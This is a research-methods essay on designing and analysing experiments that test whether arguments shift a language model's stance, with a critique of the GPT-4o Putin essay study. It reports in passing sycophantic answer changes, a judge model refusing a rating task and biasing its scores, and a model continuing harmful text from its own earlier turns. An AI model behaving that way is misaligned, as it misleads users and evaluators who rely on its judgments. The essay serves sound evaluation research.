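2. **Strip the conversation.** Each grader receives the cover task and the plan under a random code, in a fresh context, since a judge's earlier verdicts can affect later ones. Telling the grader to disregard the condition is no substitute. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared decisions about people with decisions on the same cases after removing race and gender. GPT-4.1's answers differed from its truly blind answers by 3.85 on a log-odds scale, and by 4.64 when the prompt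 told it to ignore those details. Adding a redacted copy to the same conversation left a difference of 7.25.

Labels in data files cause similar problems. Betley and colleagues gave coding agents a file of answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of four. The agents favoured answers labelled with the names of more capable models. Asking the agents to load only the columns suitable for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex, whereas telling them to load only the questions and answers worked for both. Deleting the column of model names is safer still.

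3. **Remove telltale phrases after the plan is written.** Asking the writing model to avoid them could produce the conspicuous avoidance that Holtzman and West found. Someone who doesn't know the condition should replace phrases such as "as we discussed" and "humane crowd control" with neutral ones, using the same list for every plan. Automatic redaction needs checking. When Christian and Mazor's models removed personal details under an instruction to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 33 per cent of cases and Qwen2.5 7B in 78 per cent.

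4. **Check what the removal destroyed.** A set of plans written under a direct instruction to favour animals can serve as a positive control. Suppose their stance scores exceed those of ordinary plans by 3.0 points before redaction and 2.7 after it, while the guesser's success on the main plans falls from 64 to 53 per cent. The redaction has then removed most of the clues and kept 90 per cent of the known difference. If the 3.0 falls to 1.0, it has removed much of the stance as well. Plans after the strict argument may also need more edits, which could make them read worse, so the number of edits in each condition belongs in the results.

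5. **Score stance and quality separately.** Different graders, or at least separate requests, should handle the two scales, because a grader who likes the plan's treatment of animals may also call it well organised. For stance, average differences are safer than counts of texts that cross a line. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three judges gave similar estimates of how wording moved a model's average stance, with a median spread of 0.19 points. But the share of paired texts from three commercial models that fell on opposite sides of neutral ranged from 0.6 to 11.3 per cent, depending on the judge.

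6. **Use graders from another model family and a human sample.** Judges sometimes favour their own family's writing, and the model under test may share the grader's associations. *JANUS* (2026) shows how to check. Its authors scored the slant of texts by Qwen and Llama models with a Qwen judge, then scored them again with a Llama judge. The estimated effect rose for both families, and the two increases differed by only 0.029, with an interval that included zero. People should read a random sample from every condition, also blind, since model judges can agree because they share a bias.

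7. **Report agreement.** Raw agreement includes matches that would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with

   κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In *JANUS*, a manual check of 100 cases matched the Qwen judge on 79. The two score distributions imply chance agreement of about 33 per cent, so κ = (0.79 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.69. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the judge's score was higher than the manual one. That would cancel between conditions if it happened equally often in each, so the experimenter should report agreement for each condition. High agreement under blinding is weak evidence of agreement without it. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) found that four models agreed closely when they rated statements blind and much less once they were told who had written them.

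8. **Handle refusals before unblinding.** A refusal often reveals the condition, as when a model objects to pony rides. A separate screener who doesn't know the conditions should therefore sort outputs into full refusals, partial refusals and usable plans, following a written rule, before the main graders see anything. The screener should record the stated reason too. In three of the five models that Slama and colleagues tested, between 51 and 61 per cent of refusals involving the least preferred entities called the donation a personal decision, compared with 96 to 99 per cent for the most preferred. In a paired design, dropping a refusal also drops the plan it was paired with, so the experimenter has to decide in advance whether such a pair counts as a loss, a tie or a separate outcome.

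## Analysing the data, with a worked example

Even after every output has a score, the analysis can produce a false shift. A language model normally chooses its answers partly at random, so two identical runs often differ. Two common ways of scoring a before-and-after experiment count this randomness as change.

### The null flip rate

Many studies report the percentage of answers that changed after the induction. Suppose that a model always has a probability of 0.8 of choosing mouse-proofing over glue traps. If it answers twice in separate conversations, the answers differ when it picks mouse-proofing first and traps second (0.8 × 0.2) or the reverse (0.2 × 0.8). With *p* for the probability of mouse-proofing,

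P(flip) = 2p(1 − p) = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

The null flip rate, the share of answers that flip with no induction, is therefore 32 per cent. It peaks at 50 per cent when *p* is 0.5 and falls to 2 per cent when *p* is 0.99.

The rate can be substantial even for factual questions. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, gave three commercial models the same multiple-choice questions twice, with the options in the same order. The models changed 1.7, 6.2 and 16.8 per cent of their answers. When the options were reordered, they changed 1.6, 6.7 and 21.0 per cent, so only the third model showed a detectable effect of order beyond the effect of asking again.

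The remedy is a re-ask condition, in which the experimenter asks the question twice with no induction in between. Its layout must match the main experiment's, because a model that can see its first answer tends to repeat it. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations in which a model had answered a moral question and the user then pushed back. In a control that deleted only the user's pushback, models changed their answers far less often than they would have if the two answers were independent draws. The 32 per cent therefore applies only when the model cannot see its first answer.

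The flip rate is a poor measure of a stance even after the null rate is subtracted. If the induction lowers the probability of mouse-proofing from 0.8 to 0.6, the flip rate is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44 per cent. That is 12 points above the null rate, although the probability fell by 20 points. If the induction raises the probability to 0.9, the flip rate drops to 26 per cent, below the null rate. An argument that strengthens the model's usual answer can therefore appear to have done nothing. It is better to take several samples per question in each condition and compare how often the model gives each answer.

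Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the flips, but it also makes a model that slightly prefers mouse-proofing choose it every time. A small drop in the probability of that choice, from 0.55 to 0.45, then looks like a complete reversal. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Reading the probability of a single-token answer directly, as Ren and colleagues did, removes the noise without changing the model's behaviour.

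### Regression to the mean in change scores

Ratings have a similar problem. Geng and colleagues asked models for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and counted a change as positive when it went against the side the model had first taken:

change = s × (second rating − first rating),

where *s* is +1 if the first rating was below 50 and −1 if it was above. This looks reasonable, since the aim was to argue the model out of its position. But the first rating then determines both the starting point and the sign, so noise in it doesn't cancel.

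Take a model whose true rating is 55, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 10. Nothing happens between the two ratings. The first rating is above 50 in 69 per cent of runs and averages 60.1 in those runs. The second rating averages 55 as always, so the score is +5.1. In the other 31 per cent, the first rating averages 43.6, the second again averages 55, and the score is +11.4. The overall mean is

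0.69 × 5.1 + 0.31 × 11.4 ≈ 7 points.

For a true rating μ and standard deviation σ, the general formula is

E[change] = 2σ φ((50 − μ)/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Here it gives 2 × 10 × 0.352 = 7.04. The artefact is largest for a neutral model, at 8.0 points, and shrinks to 1.1 points when the true rating is 70.

This is regression to the mean. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* explains that when two measurements are imperfectly correlated, an extreme value in one tends to go with a less extreme value in the other. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that this can be mistaken for the effect of a health programme, and recommends comparison with a control group or a period without the programme. The re-ask condition serves the same purpose as these comparisons.

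Averaging several first ratings also reduces the artefact, from 7 points to 2.4 with 4 samples and to below 0.1 with 25. The simplest solution is to base the sign on the direction of the argument, so that any movement towards the strict view counts as positive, whatever the first rating was. Noise then averages to zero.

The artefact can return if the experimenter analyses only the questions on which the model first opposed the argument. Some of those first answers were unusual for the model, and it will tend to return to its usual answer even without the argument. Huang and Zhang tested this by replaying answers that each model gave less than half the time. When the user disagreed with these answers, nine of ten models returned to their usual answer 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points more often than they did without the user's comment. Two of the models abandoned about 39 per cent of the unusual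 answers even when the user agreed with them.

### An invented study

All the figures in this study are invented. In the probe task, the model makes 40 separate choices for the city, such as whether to use glue traps or mouse-proofing. An answer scores 100 if it spares the animals and 0 if it doesn't, so the average score is the percentage of animal-friendly choices. The choices were selected in a pilot because a model in a fresh conversation picks each option about half the time. The pro condition uses the strict argument, and the con condition uses the argument for human convenience.

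| Earlier text | Average score | Pro score minus this score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 16 |
| Neutral filler | 54 | 12 |
| Balanced discussion of animals | 57 | 9 |
| Pro argument | 66 | – |
| Con argument | 52 | 14 (half is 7) |

Compared with an empty context window, the pro argument seems to add 16 points. Unrelated text adds 4 points, which reduces the estimate to 12. A balanced discussion of animals adds another 3, which reduces it to 9. The mirror contrast, which is half the difference between the pro and con scores, gives an estimate of 7.

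The pro and con scores average 59, which is 9 points above the empty window. The original 16-point difference therefore consists of 9 points common to both arguments and 7 that depend on which side is argued. Someone who compared the con argument only with the empty window would conclude that arguing against animals had helped them by 2 points.

The estimates of 9 and 7 differ because the balanced discussion scored 57 rather than 59. Arguing with the model may add 2 points whichever side the user takes, or the pro argument may simply be more effective than the con argument. We cannot tell from the scores which explanation is right. Both estimates also include any effect of wording specific to each side.

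### How much data the study has

Each condition has 1,000 answers, with 25 samples of each of the 40 choices. Answers to the same question resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 1,000 independent answers would. The within-probe correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the total variation that lies between questions. Here ρ is 0.07, close to the 0.066 that Temkit estimated for the items in AMEL, where 8,387 scores carried as much information as about 870 independent ones.

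The design effect is the factor by which the correlation inflates the variance of an average. With *m* samples per question,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 24 × 0.07 = 2.68,

effective sample = 1,000 / 2.68 ≈ 373.

The 95 per cent margin of error for the 9-point difference between the pro argument and the balanced discussion is then

1.96 × √[(66 × 34 + 57 × 43) / 373] ≈ 7 points.

The products 66 × 34 and 57 × 43 are the variances of answers that score 0 or 100. The true difference could plausibly be from 2 to 16 points. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent would give a margin of about 4 and make the result look much more certain. Miller found a larger discrepancy on a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

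The correlation is this low only because the questions selected for the pilot had similar scores. In a more varied set, it might be 0.5. The effective sample would then be 77 and the margin about 15 points, too wide to detect a 9-point effect.

Sampling more answers per question soon stops helping. Even with unlimited answers to the same 40 questions, the effective sample could not exceed 40/0.07 = 571, and the margin would still be 5.6 points. Doubling the number of questions to 80, with 25 samples each, would reduce it to 4.9 points.

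Both conditions use the same 40 questions, so the experimenter can also gain precision by comparing the conditions question by question. This removes differences in how animal-friendly the answers to each question usually are. If the argument shifted the answers to every question by the same amount, the margin would fall from 7 points to about 4. The software library *evalci* (2026) handles repeated sampling, paired questions and multiple tests. Another option is a clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws whole questions at random, keeping all the answers to each question together, and recalculates the difference each time.

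### Why one transcript is not enough

The calculation so far assumes that each answer follows its own induction. It takes much less compute to hold one conversation in which the model comes to accept the strict view, save it, and sample 1,000 answers from that point. This gives a precise estimate of that conversation's effect, but not of the strict argument's effect in general, because the conversation may contain an unusually vivid example or an early concession that other versions lack.

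A related mistake, which psychologists call the fixed-effect fallacy, is to treat a sample of stimuli as if it were the only set of interest. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies the idea to studies that take only one output per prompt, where the prompt's effect can't be separated from random variation. Taking 1,000 outputs from one transcript solves that problem, but the effect of the position still can't be separated from the effect of the transcript.

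Suppose that transcripts of the same kind differ in the average score they produce, with a standard deviation of 8 points. If each condition uses *J* transcripts, the margin of error becomes approximately

1.96 × √(12.6 + 2 × 8² / J),

where 12.6 is the variance from the previous calculation. With one transcript per condition, the margin is 23 points. With 5 it is 12, and with 25 it is 8. One transcript also gives no information about how much transcripts vary, so the experimenter would still calculate a margin of 7 and have no warning that it was wrong.

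A practical design uses 25 separately generated transcripts per condition and gives each of the 40 choices to a separate branch of every transcript. This still produces 1,000 answers. The balanced discussion needs as many transcripts as the pro argument, since a single odd placebo would distort the difference just as much. The analysis can then use a linear mixed model, as D'Avenia and Basile did, with a term for each source of variation:

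score = condition + question + transcript + (question × condition) + noise.

The term in brackets allows the argument to affect some questions more than others. Without it, the regression would make the average effect look too certain.

### Pre-registration and multiple comparisons

The invented study offers at least four estimates of the effect, from 7 to 16 points. An experimenter who chooses among them after seeing the results can publish the most impressive one. Pre-registration prevents this by making the plan public before the main runs. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends specifying the unit of analysis, how to handle multiple tests and when to stop collecting data. For the city, the plan would also name the main contrast, the direction of change expected on each task, and the rules for refusals and unreadable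 answers.

The stopping rule matters because extra runs are easy to add. Someone who tests at the 5 per cent level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14 per cent chance of a false positive.

Testing many models and tasks causes the same kind of problem. Five models and four tasks give 20 tests. If the tests are independent and no effect exists, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The 9-point difference has a p-value of 0.011, which is significant for a single test but not for one of five, where the threshold is 0.01. Holm's method gives the same protection but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first that isn't significant. If one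 other model had a p-value of 0.001, the threshold for the 9-point difference would be 0.0125, and the difference would be significant.

A correction covers only the tests that the experimenter counts. Huang and Zhang applied Holm's method to nine main tests but acknowledge that they chose the nine after a first analysis, so the correction does not cover that choice. They then repeated one main comparison with 80 new questions and reworded pushback. The difference fell from 0.86 to 0.65 but remained clearly above zero. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) took the safer approach of specifying the test before running any comparison, and corrected for six comparisons per model.

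### Showing that an effect is absent

Some controls are supposed to produce no change, but a non-significant result cannot confirm that there was none. Huang and Zhang therefore call an effect "unresolved" when its interval includes zero.

An equivalence test, such as the one Salomon and colleagues planned for their filler, asks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The experimenter first chooses a bound. At the 5 per cent level, the test succeeds if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies within the bound on both sides of zero. (Their 95 per cent interval is a stricter version.)

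Suppose the invented study also includes 40 choices between two almost equally worn bridges, one of which is named after an animal. Topic priming might favour that bridge, but the strict view gives no reason to repair it first. The experimenter sets the bound at 3 points because leakage of that size could explain a third of the 9-point effect. The model picks the animal's bridge 51 per cent of the time after the pro argument and 50 per cent after the balanced discussion. With the same effective sample of 373, the 90 per cent interval runs from −5 to +7. The test fails despite the 1-point difference, because the interval includes leakage of up to 7 points. If the difference stayed at 1 point, the study would need about nine times as many bridge questions to pass.

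Widening the bound to 8 after seeing this interval would make the test succeed and prove very little.

### Unreadable answers

Some outputs will contain no usable choice, perhaps because the model wrote "it depends". The worst-case calculation that Temkit made for such answers works here too. Suppose that 5 per cent of answers are unreadable after both the pro argument and the balanced discussion, and that the scores of 66 and 57 come from the rest. If every unreadable answer counts against the effect, the scores become

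pro: 0.95 × 66 + 0.05 × 0 = 62.7

balanced: 0.95 × 57 + 0.05 × 100 = 59.2.

The difference falls from 9 points to about 3.5. Under the opposite assumption it rises to 13.5. If about 8 per cent of answers in each condition were unreadable, the worst-case difference would be zero. These bounds do not include sampling error. If a result does not hold in the worst case, the experimenter needs evidence about what the unreadable answers meant. Asking the model to give its final choice on a separate line is usually easier than arguing about unreadable answers afterwards.

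Answers that the software misreads are harder to notice. Temkit's first program for extracting answers recognised "no" more readily than "yes". A balanced version changed 1,643 answers from "no" to "yes" and strengthened the overall effect from −0.14 to −0.17. The blind human check should therefore cover answer extraction too.

### From results to conclusions

In the table, "matches" means that the difference passed an equivalence test. The invented study belongs in the fifth row because its arguments differ in wording as well as position, and it has not tested the influence of the user's wishes.

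| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Answers flip no more often than in the re-ask condition | The flips are no evidence of an effect. A comparison of average scores may still find one. |
| Pro exceeds no context but matches filler | Earlier text changes the answers, whatever its subject. |
| Pro exceeds filler but matches the balanced discussion | Discussing the topic changes the answers. Any extra effect of the argument is smaller than the bound. |
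| Pro and con both exceed the balanced discussion by similar amounts | Being argued with changes the answers, whichever side the user takes. |
| Pro exceeds both the balanced discussion and con, but the wording or the user's wishes also differ | Something specific to the pro argument has an effect. It may be the position, the wording or a hint about what the user wants. |
| The same pattern remains with matched wording, a cover task and a new speaker, and the negative-control tasks match | Stance transfer, for this model, these tasks and this distance from the argument. |
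| The same pattern remains, but the negative-control tasks change too | Leakage is present. Stance transfer may be as well, but its size is unknown. |
| The interval includes zero and extends beyond the bound | The result is unresolved. |
| The interval lies within the bound, and the positive control worked | Any effect on this task is smaller than the bound. |
| The positive control failed | The missing effect says nothing about the induction. |
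| Each condition used only one transcript | The two transcripts have different effects. The position may not be the reason. |
| The worst-case treatment of unreadable answers reverses the effect | The direction depends on what the unreadable answers meant. |

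## Judging the GPT-4o essay-writing experiment

An essay-writing experiment on GPT-4o is a good first case for these controls because the researchers expected the objection that earlier text can influence any later answer, and designed a condition to address it. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had the model write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. Its ratings shifted toward the essay's position, and shifted more when the prompt told the model it could choose which essay to write. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o has a functional counterpart of the human sense of self, though not consciousness.

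The method, called induced compliance, comes from social psychology. People who write an essay against their own view often move towards the position they argued for. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, the conflict between what they wrote and what they believe is uncomfortable, and changing the belief relieves the discomfort. People who were ordered to write the essay can explain it by the order, so the theory predicts more change in people who think they freely chose to write it.

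### The first study

Study 1 consisted of 150 conversations on the ChatGPT website, 50 for each kind of essay. The researchers asked the model for about 600 words arguing that Putin was either a good or a bad leader. They told it that it could choose freely, but that they already had some essays on one side and needed more on the other. In the control conversations, the model wrote about the normal distribution.

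In the next message, the researchers introduced "an unrelated task" and told the model not to base its answers on the previous one. They then asked about Putin's overall leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision, with each question in a separate branch of the conversation. GPT-4o answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers combined the answers into one score, standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all conversations.

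The average score was 1.04 after essays for Putin, 0.00 after control essays on the normal distribution and −1.03 after essays against him. Dividing the differences from the control by the spread within the groups gives effect sizes (*d*) of 2.16 and 1.80. Lehr and colleagues' comparison of these effects with smaller ones in people is misleading, because the spread in a human experiment reflects how much people disagree about Putin. Fifty runs of GPT-4o are more like one person answering 50 times, so the spread is small and even a modest shift produces a large *d*. On the original scale, the ratings rose by about 0.75 points on average after a favourable essay and fell by about 0.64 after a hostile one.

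### What choice added

Study 2 had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. Half the prompts offered a choice, as before. The others said that the model "must" write a particular essay and ended with "I insist". The table shows the average standardised scores.

| Essay | Ordered | Chosen | Chosen minus ordered | After subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 | +0.395 | +0.290 |
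| Normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 | +0.105 | – |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 | −0.168 | −0.273 |

The last column subtracts 0.105, the amount by which the choice wording raised ratings of Putin even after an essay about statistics. The results, +0.290 and −0.273, are the interactions between choice and essay type. Their near-symmetry depends on the 0.105, which is itself not significantly different from zero. The mirror comparison avoids this problem because it doesn't use the control. The gap between favourable and hostile essays was 1.759 without a choice and 2.322 with one, so choice widened it by 0.563, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.39 to 0.74.

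When the model was ordered to write the essay, the gap was 76 per cent as large as when it had a choice, so most of the shift occurred without any choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that ordinary effects of context may explain this part, and base their argument on the remaining 24 per cent. They reason that a positive essay should make later text more positive whether or not the model chose to write it.

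The individual questions give a more complicated picture. The next table shows the interactions in points on the seven-point scale.

| Question | Average control rating | Effect of choice, essay for Putin | Effect of choice, essay against Putin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 3.8 | +0.21 | −0.26 |
| Effect on Russia | 2.9 | +0.54 | −0.01 |
| Economic policies | 4.3 | +0.02 | −0.30 |
| Vision | 5.1 | +0.01 | −0.05 |

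Choice amplified the shift in both directions on only one of the four questions. On two others, it mattered only for the essay that conflicted with GPT-4o's usual view, which could be read as evidence of dissonance. These were the favourable essay on Putin's effect on Russia, which GPT-4o usually viewed negatively, and the hostile essay on his economic policies, which it usually viewed slightly positively. But a limited range of answers would produce the same pattern. In a pilot, ratings of Putin's effect on Russia after hostile essays were almost all exactly 2, with or without a choice, so there may have been no room for choice to lower them further. Neither explanation fits the question about vision, where a hostile essay lowered the rating but choice made no difference.

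The comparison with people is also less secure, because an effect of choice in GPT-4o may match the theory better than it matches human behaviour. When 39 laboratories ran the essay experiment with 4,898 participants, attitudes did not differ significantly between the high-choice and low-choice groups. However, participants who wrote against their own view shifted their attitudes more than those who wrote a neutral essay.

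### Whether the chosen essays were more persuasive

GPT-4o wrote a new essay in every conversation, so the choice prompt might have produced better essays, which then influenced the ratings more. To check, the researchers had Claude 3.5 rate the 600 essays about Putin on four scales: the author's apparent opinion of Putin's leadership, positivity towards him, clarity, and how satisfying the argument would be to someone who already agreed. They had planned to ask about persuasiveness directly, but in an early test Claude refused to call favourable essays persuasive and gave lower marks to the more favourable ones.

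The chosen essays were slightly more positive about Putin than the ordered ones. Favourable essays averaged 6.41 on positivity when chosen and 6.28 when ordered, and hostile essays averaged 1.14 and 1.04. The result for hostile essays counts against the rival explanation, because the chosen essays were slightly milder yet led to lower ratings of Putin. Controlling for all four scales in the regression reduced the effect of choice only from 0.563 to 0.528.

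This is good evidence against a difference in general quality. Even if Claude's ratings were so noisy that they captured only half the real differences on these scales, the corrected drop would be roughly 0.07 instead of 0.035. The larger problem is that adjusting for the ratings removes only the differences they measure. Two essays could both score 6.4 for positivity, but one about Russia's recovery from the 1990s might raise the rating of Putin's effect on Russia more than one about his diplomacy. Most scores were also close to the ends of the scales, which left Claude little room to separate a strong essay from a very strong one.

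### The critique and the reply

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated Study 1 three times but varied whether GPT-4o wrote the essay or the user supplied it. The first version used the chat website, the second used the API, and the third put the whole exchange into a single message with labels showing who had written each part. In all three, ratings of Putin followed the direction of the essay, whoever had written it.

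The main shift therefore does not require the model to have written anything. This undermines a dissonance explanation of Study 1, since reading another person's essay gives the reader nothing to justify. Authorship could still have an influence, because the shift can occur in both conditions and be larger in one. The letter presents its results as bar charts and gives no effect sizes in the text. The shifts could also have different causes. A user who supplies an essay praising Putin may seem to admire him, so the model might be agreeing with the user in that condition and with its own earlier text when it wrote the essay itself.

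Cummins and colleagues also argue that all text enters the context window regardless of its author, so the model does not meaningfully distinguish its own words from the user's. This conclusion doesn't follow from the premise, which is correct, because the window also contains markers that identify the speaker. Liu, Wang and colleagues found, for example, that Grok 4.1 continued harmful text from its own earlier messages far more often than when the same text came from a software tool.

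The critics did not repeat Study 2, so they have no data comparing essays written by choice with essays written under orders. They argue that arbitrary changes in a prompt's format or wording can strongly affect a model's output, and that nothing shows the choice effect to be different. That is a fair view of where the burden of proof lies, but arbitrary sensitivity alone would not predict that choice strengthens the effect of both kinds of essay, as it did in the combined score.

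In their reply, Lehr and colleagues reject the charge of treating the model as human, since they had called its behaviour mimicry. They also present new data which, they say, invalidate the critics' evidence. Data could do that if GPT-4o shifted more after its own essay than after the same essay from a user, or if the choice wording mattered only when the model was the author. Either result would mean that authorship matters, but Lehr and colleagues would still need to show that the choice wording does not act as an instruction.

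### The experiment against the controls

**Off-topic placebo.** The essay on the normal distribution matches the others in length, but it is not about Putin, takes no side and contains no praise or blame. These differences matter less because the study also has a mirror condition, which largely removes the effects of subject and form. In Study 1, the average of the pro- and anti-Putin scores almost equalled the control score, which suggests that writing about Putin had little overall effect in either direction. A placebo that praised or condemned something else, such as daylight saving time, would have shown how much of the shift came from tone, which the mirror condition does not remove.

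The experiment's most serious weakness is probably that its questions ask for a verdict on the subject of the essay. An essay that calls Putin a good leader makes "good" a likely answer through repetition of the word, its tone and the position it takes, and all three predict the same rating. Even a perfect result on these questions would show only that the essay changed the model's answer to the question the essay addressed.

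The "unrelated task" message had the same wording in every condition, but it was true only in the control group. Rating Putin is plainly related to writing an essay about him, and the message itself refers back to the essay. Two pilots suggest that the message affects the choice result. Without it, the gap in ratings between favourable and hostile essays was 15 per cent larger when GPT-4o had a choice of essay than when it did not. With the message, the gap was 58 per cent larger.

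Lehr and colleagues think the instruction "do not base your answers on the prior task" removed demand characteristics, which had been stronger when the model was ordered to write the essay because an order suggests that the user cares about the answer. Alternatively, that instruction and the words "you must" may together have given the model two reasons to discount the essay. The pilots had only 20 conversations per condition, so neither explanation has strong support. Lehr and colleagues used the version with the instruction in the main study partly because it gave the clearer choice effect. Preregistration keeps this selection from biasing the main study's significance test but does not show that the effect extends to other wordings.

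Besides leaving GPT-4o free to choose, the choice prompt mentions both sides and gives a reason for preferring one, while the order gives no reason and insists. In the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), Mahzarin Banaji, who led the study with Lehr, describes the free-choice condition as one in which GPT knew which essay would help the researchers more. The condition is thus partly an appeal for help. Simple repetition of words cannot explain the result, because the order for a favourable essay contains more favourable words but had the smaller effect. The main study included no plain request, such as "please write an essay in favour of Putin", so it cannot show whether choice strengthened the shift or the order weakened it.

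The last pilot, which used the API, included a third wording that told the model it had been randomly assigned to one side. This wording offers no more choice than an order, yet the gap between favourable and hostile essays was 1.64, compared with 1.25 under orders and 2.15 with a choice. Using random assignment instead of orders as the no-choice condition reduces the apparent effect of choice from 0.91 to 0.52. With about 20 conversations per condition, the difference between the random-assignment and order conditions falls just short of significance.

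One branch of the same pilot asked the model whether it had chosen freely. In the choice condition, it often answered that it had not. On the dissonance account, this should have weakened the effect of choice compared with orders, but that effect was 0.94 with the question and 0.91 without it. Because models report such influences unreliably, this result is only modest evidence against the account.

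Inference from the transcript could explain the choice effect without assuming a self or an arbitrary quirk. An assistant that chose to write the favourable essay is more likely to approve of Putin than one that had no choice. A model that predicts how the assistant in the transcript will continue should therefore rate Putin higher after the chosen essay. In the terms of Bigelow and colleagues, a chosen essay is stronger evidence for the concept "this assistant approves of Putin". This explanation is close to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. If this explanation is right, the choice effect could involve a stance, but the model would have inferred it from the transcript just as it might infer a stranger's.

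### Using the same essay in every condition

A yoked design, in which matched conditions receive identical material, would separate most of these explanations. An experimenter cannot make a person the author of an essay that somebody else wrote. With a model, the experimenter can insert any essay as the assistant's earlier reply, and the model then processes the same words in the same position as if it had just generated them. (A model that reasons privately before answering would lack that reasoning, so it should be switched off or left out in every condition.)

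The 600 essays from Study 2 are public and could serve as the material. Each would appear in all of these conditions:

| Condition | How the essay appears | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | The assistant's reply to an offer of choice | The effect of choice wording, against "ordered" |
| Ordered | The assistant's reply to "you must" | The effect of an order, against "requested" |
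| Requested | The assistant's reply to a plain request for that side | Whether choice adds to the shift or an order reduces it |
| Supplied | Text from the user, who asks for spelling corrections | The effect of authorship, against "requested" |
| Quoted | Part of a record of another assistant's conversation, chosen or ordered | Whether the model predicts the same choice effect in somebody else |

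In the quoted condition, the experimenter asks the model how the other assistant would rate Putin. If the predicted ratings differ between chosen and ordered essays as much as the model's own ratings do, inference from the transcript is enough to explain the choice effect.

Because each essay appears after both prompts, the design can also separate the effect of the prompt from that of the essay's text. Here are invented results for the gap between favourable and hostile essays, with two of the four figures close to those in Study 2:

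| Origin of the essays | Shown as chosen | Shown as ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Written with a choice | 2.32 | 2.20 |
| Written under orders | 1.90 | 1.76 |

In this invented case, changing the prompt while keeping the essays adds 0.13 on average, and changing the essays while keeping the prompt adds 0.43. About three quarters of the choice effect therefore comes from differences in the essays that Claude's four scales did not capture. If the two figures were reversed, the covariate analysis would have been right. Detecting an effect as small as 0.13 would take nearly 600 conversations per condition with unmatched essays, but comparing the same essay across prompts should reduce that number.

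Even with identical essays, tone and position predict the same ratings of Putin, so the experiment also needs probes about other subjects for which they predict different answers. A model that has adopted a favourable view of Putin should judge Western sanctions against Russia more harshly, whereas a model that has only picked up the essay's praise should judge them more kindly. A nineteenth-century explorer can serve as a negative control, because a carried-over tone might change the explorer's rating but a view of Putin gives no reason to change it. If the same essays lowered ratings of the sanctions more when chosen than when ordered, and the chosen essays left the explorer's rating unchanged, the result would be much harder to explain as leakage.

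Any such test should use current models, since the original experiment tested one model on one website in October 2024. The findings also depended on the setting. Refusals were rare on the website, but in the API pilot GPT-4o refused to answer at least one question about Putin in all 20 control conversations where it was given orders rather than a choice. Lehr and colleagues also suspected that an unannounced update had weakened the choice effect during their pilots. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) looked for signs of dissonance in five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3, but it used contradictory or changing prompts instead of essays, so it did not test whether the choice effect occurs in other models.

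## Judging belief shifts after debate, persuasion and reading

The GPT-4o experiment covered one subject and measured only ratings. Geng and colleagues tried a much wider range of influences, from debates to whole books, and measured models' decisions as well as their opinions. GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its stated positions after a debate, and 72.7 per cent after another model tried to persuade it with facts. But the paper reports no condition in which a model answered twice with nothing in between, so readers have to infer from the pattern of results how much of each figure comes from the earlier text.

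### The study and its main results

For the conversations, the researchers paired models from different families. Each pair discussed 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse, with three runs of each. In a debate, each model argued for its own view and could use any approach. In the persuasion condition, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's position with one of five techniques: information, appeals to values, social norms, empathy, or endorsements by respected figures.

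In the reading condition, the researchers put a political text of up to 80,000 words in the context window and asked the model to summarise the parts that captured the text's spirit. They classed seven texts as conservative, including Machiavelli's *The Prince* and *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, and seven as progressive, including Marx's *Capital* and a 2010 speech by Bernie Sanders. In the research condition, an agent searched the web for material on the same works. The models took a side on 51 policy questions before and after the reading or research, and carried out tasks that implied a side.

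| Model | Debate | Persuasion by information | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
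| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

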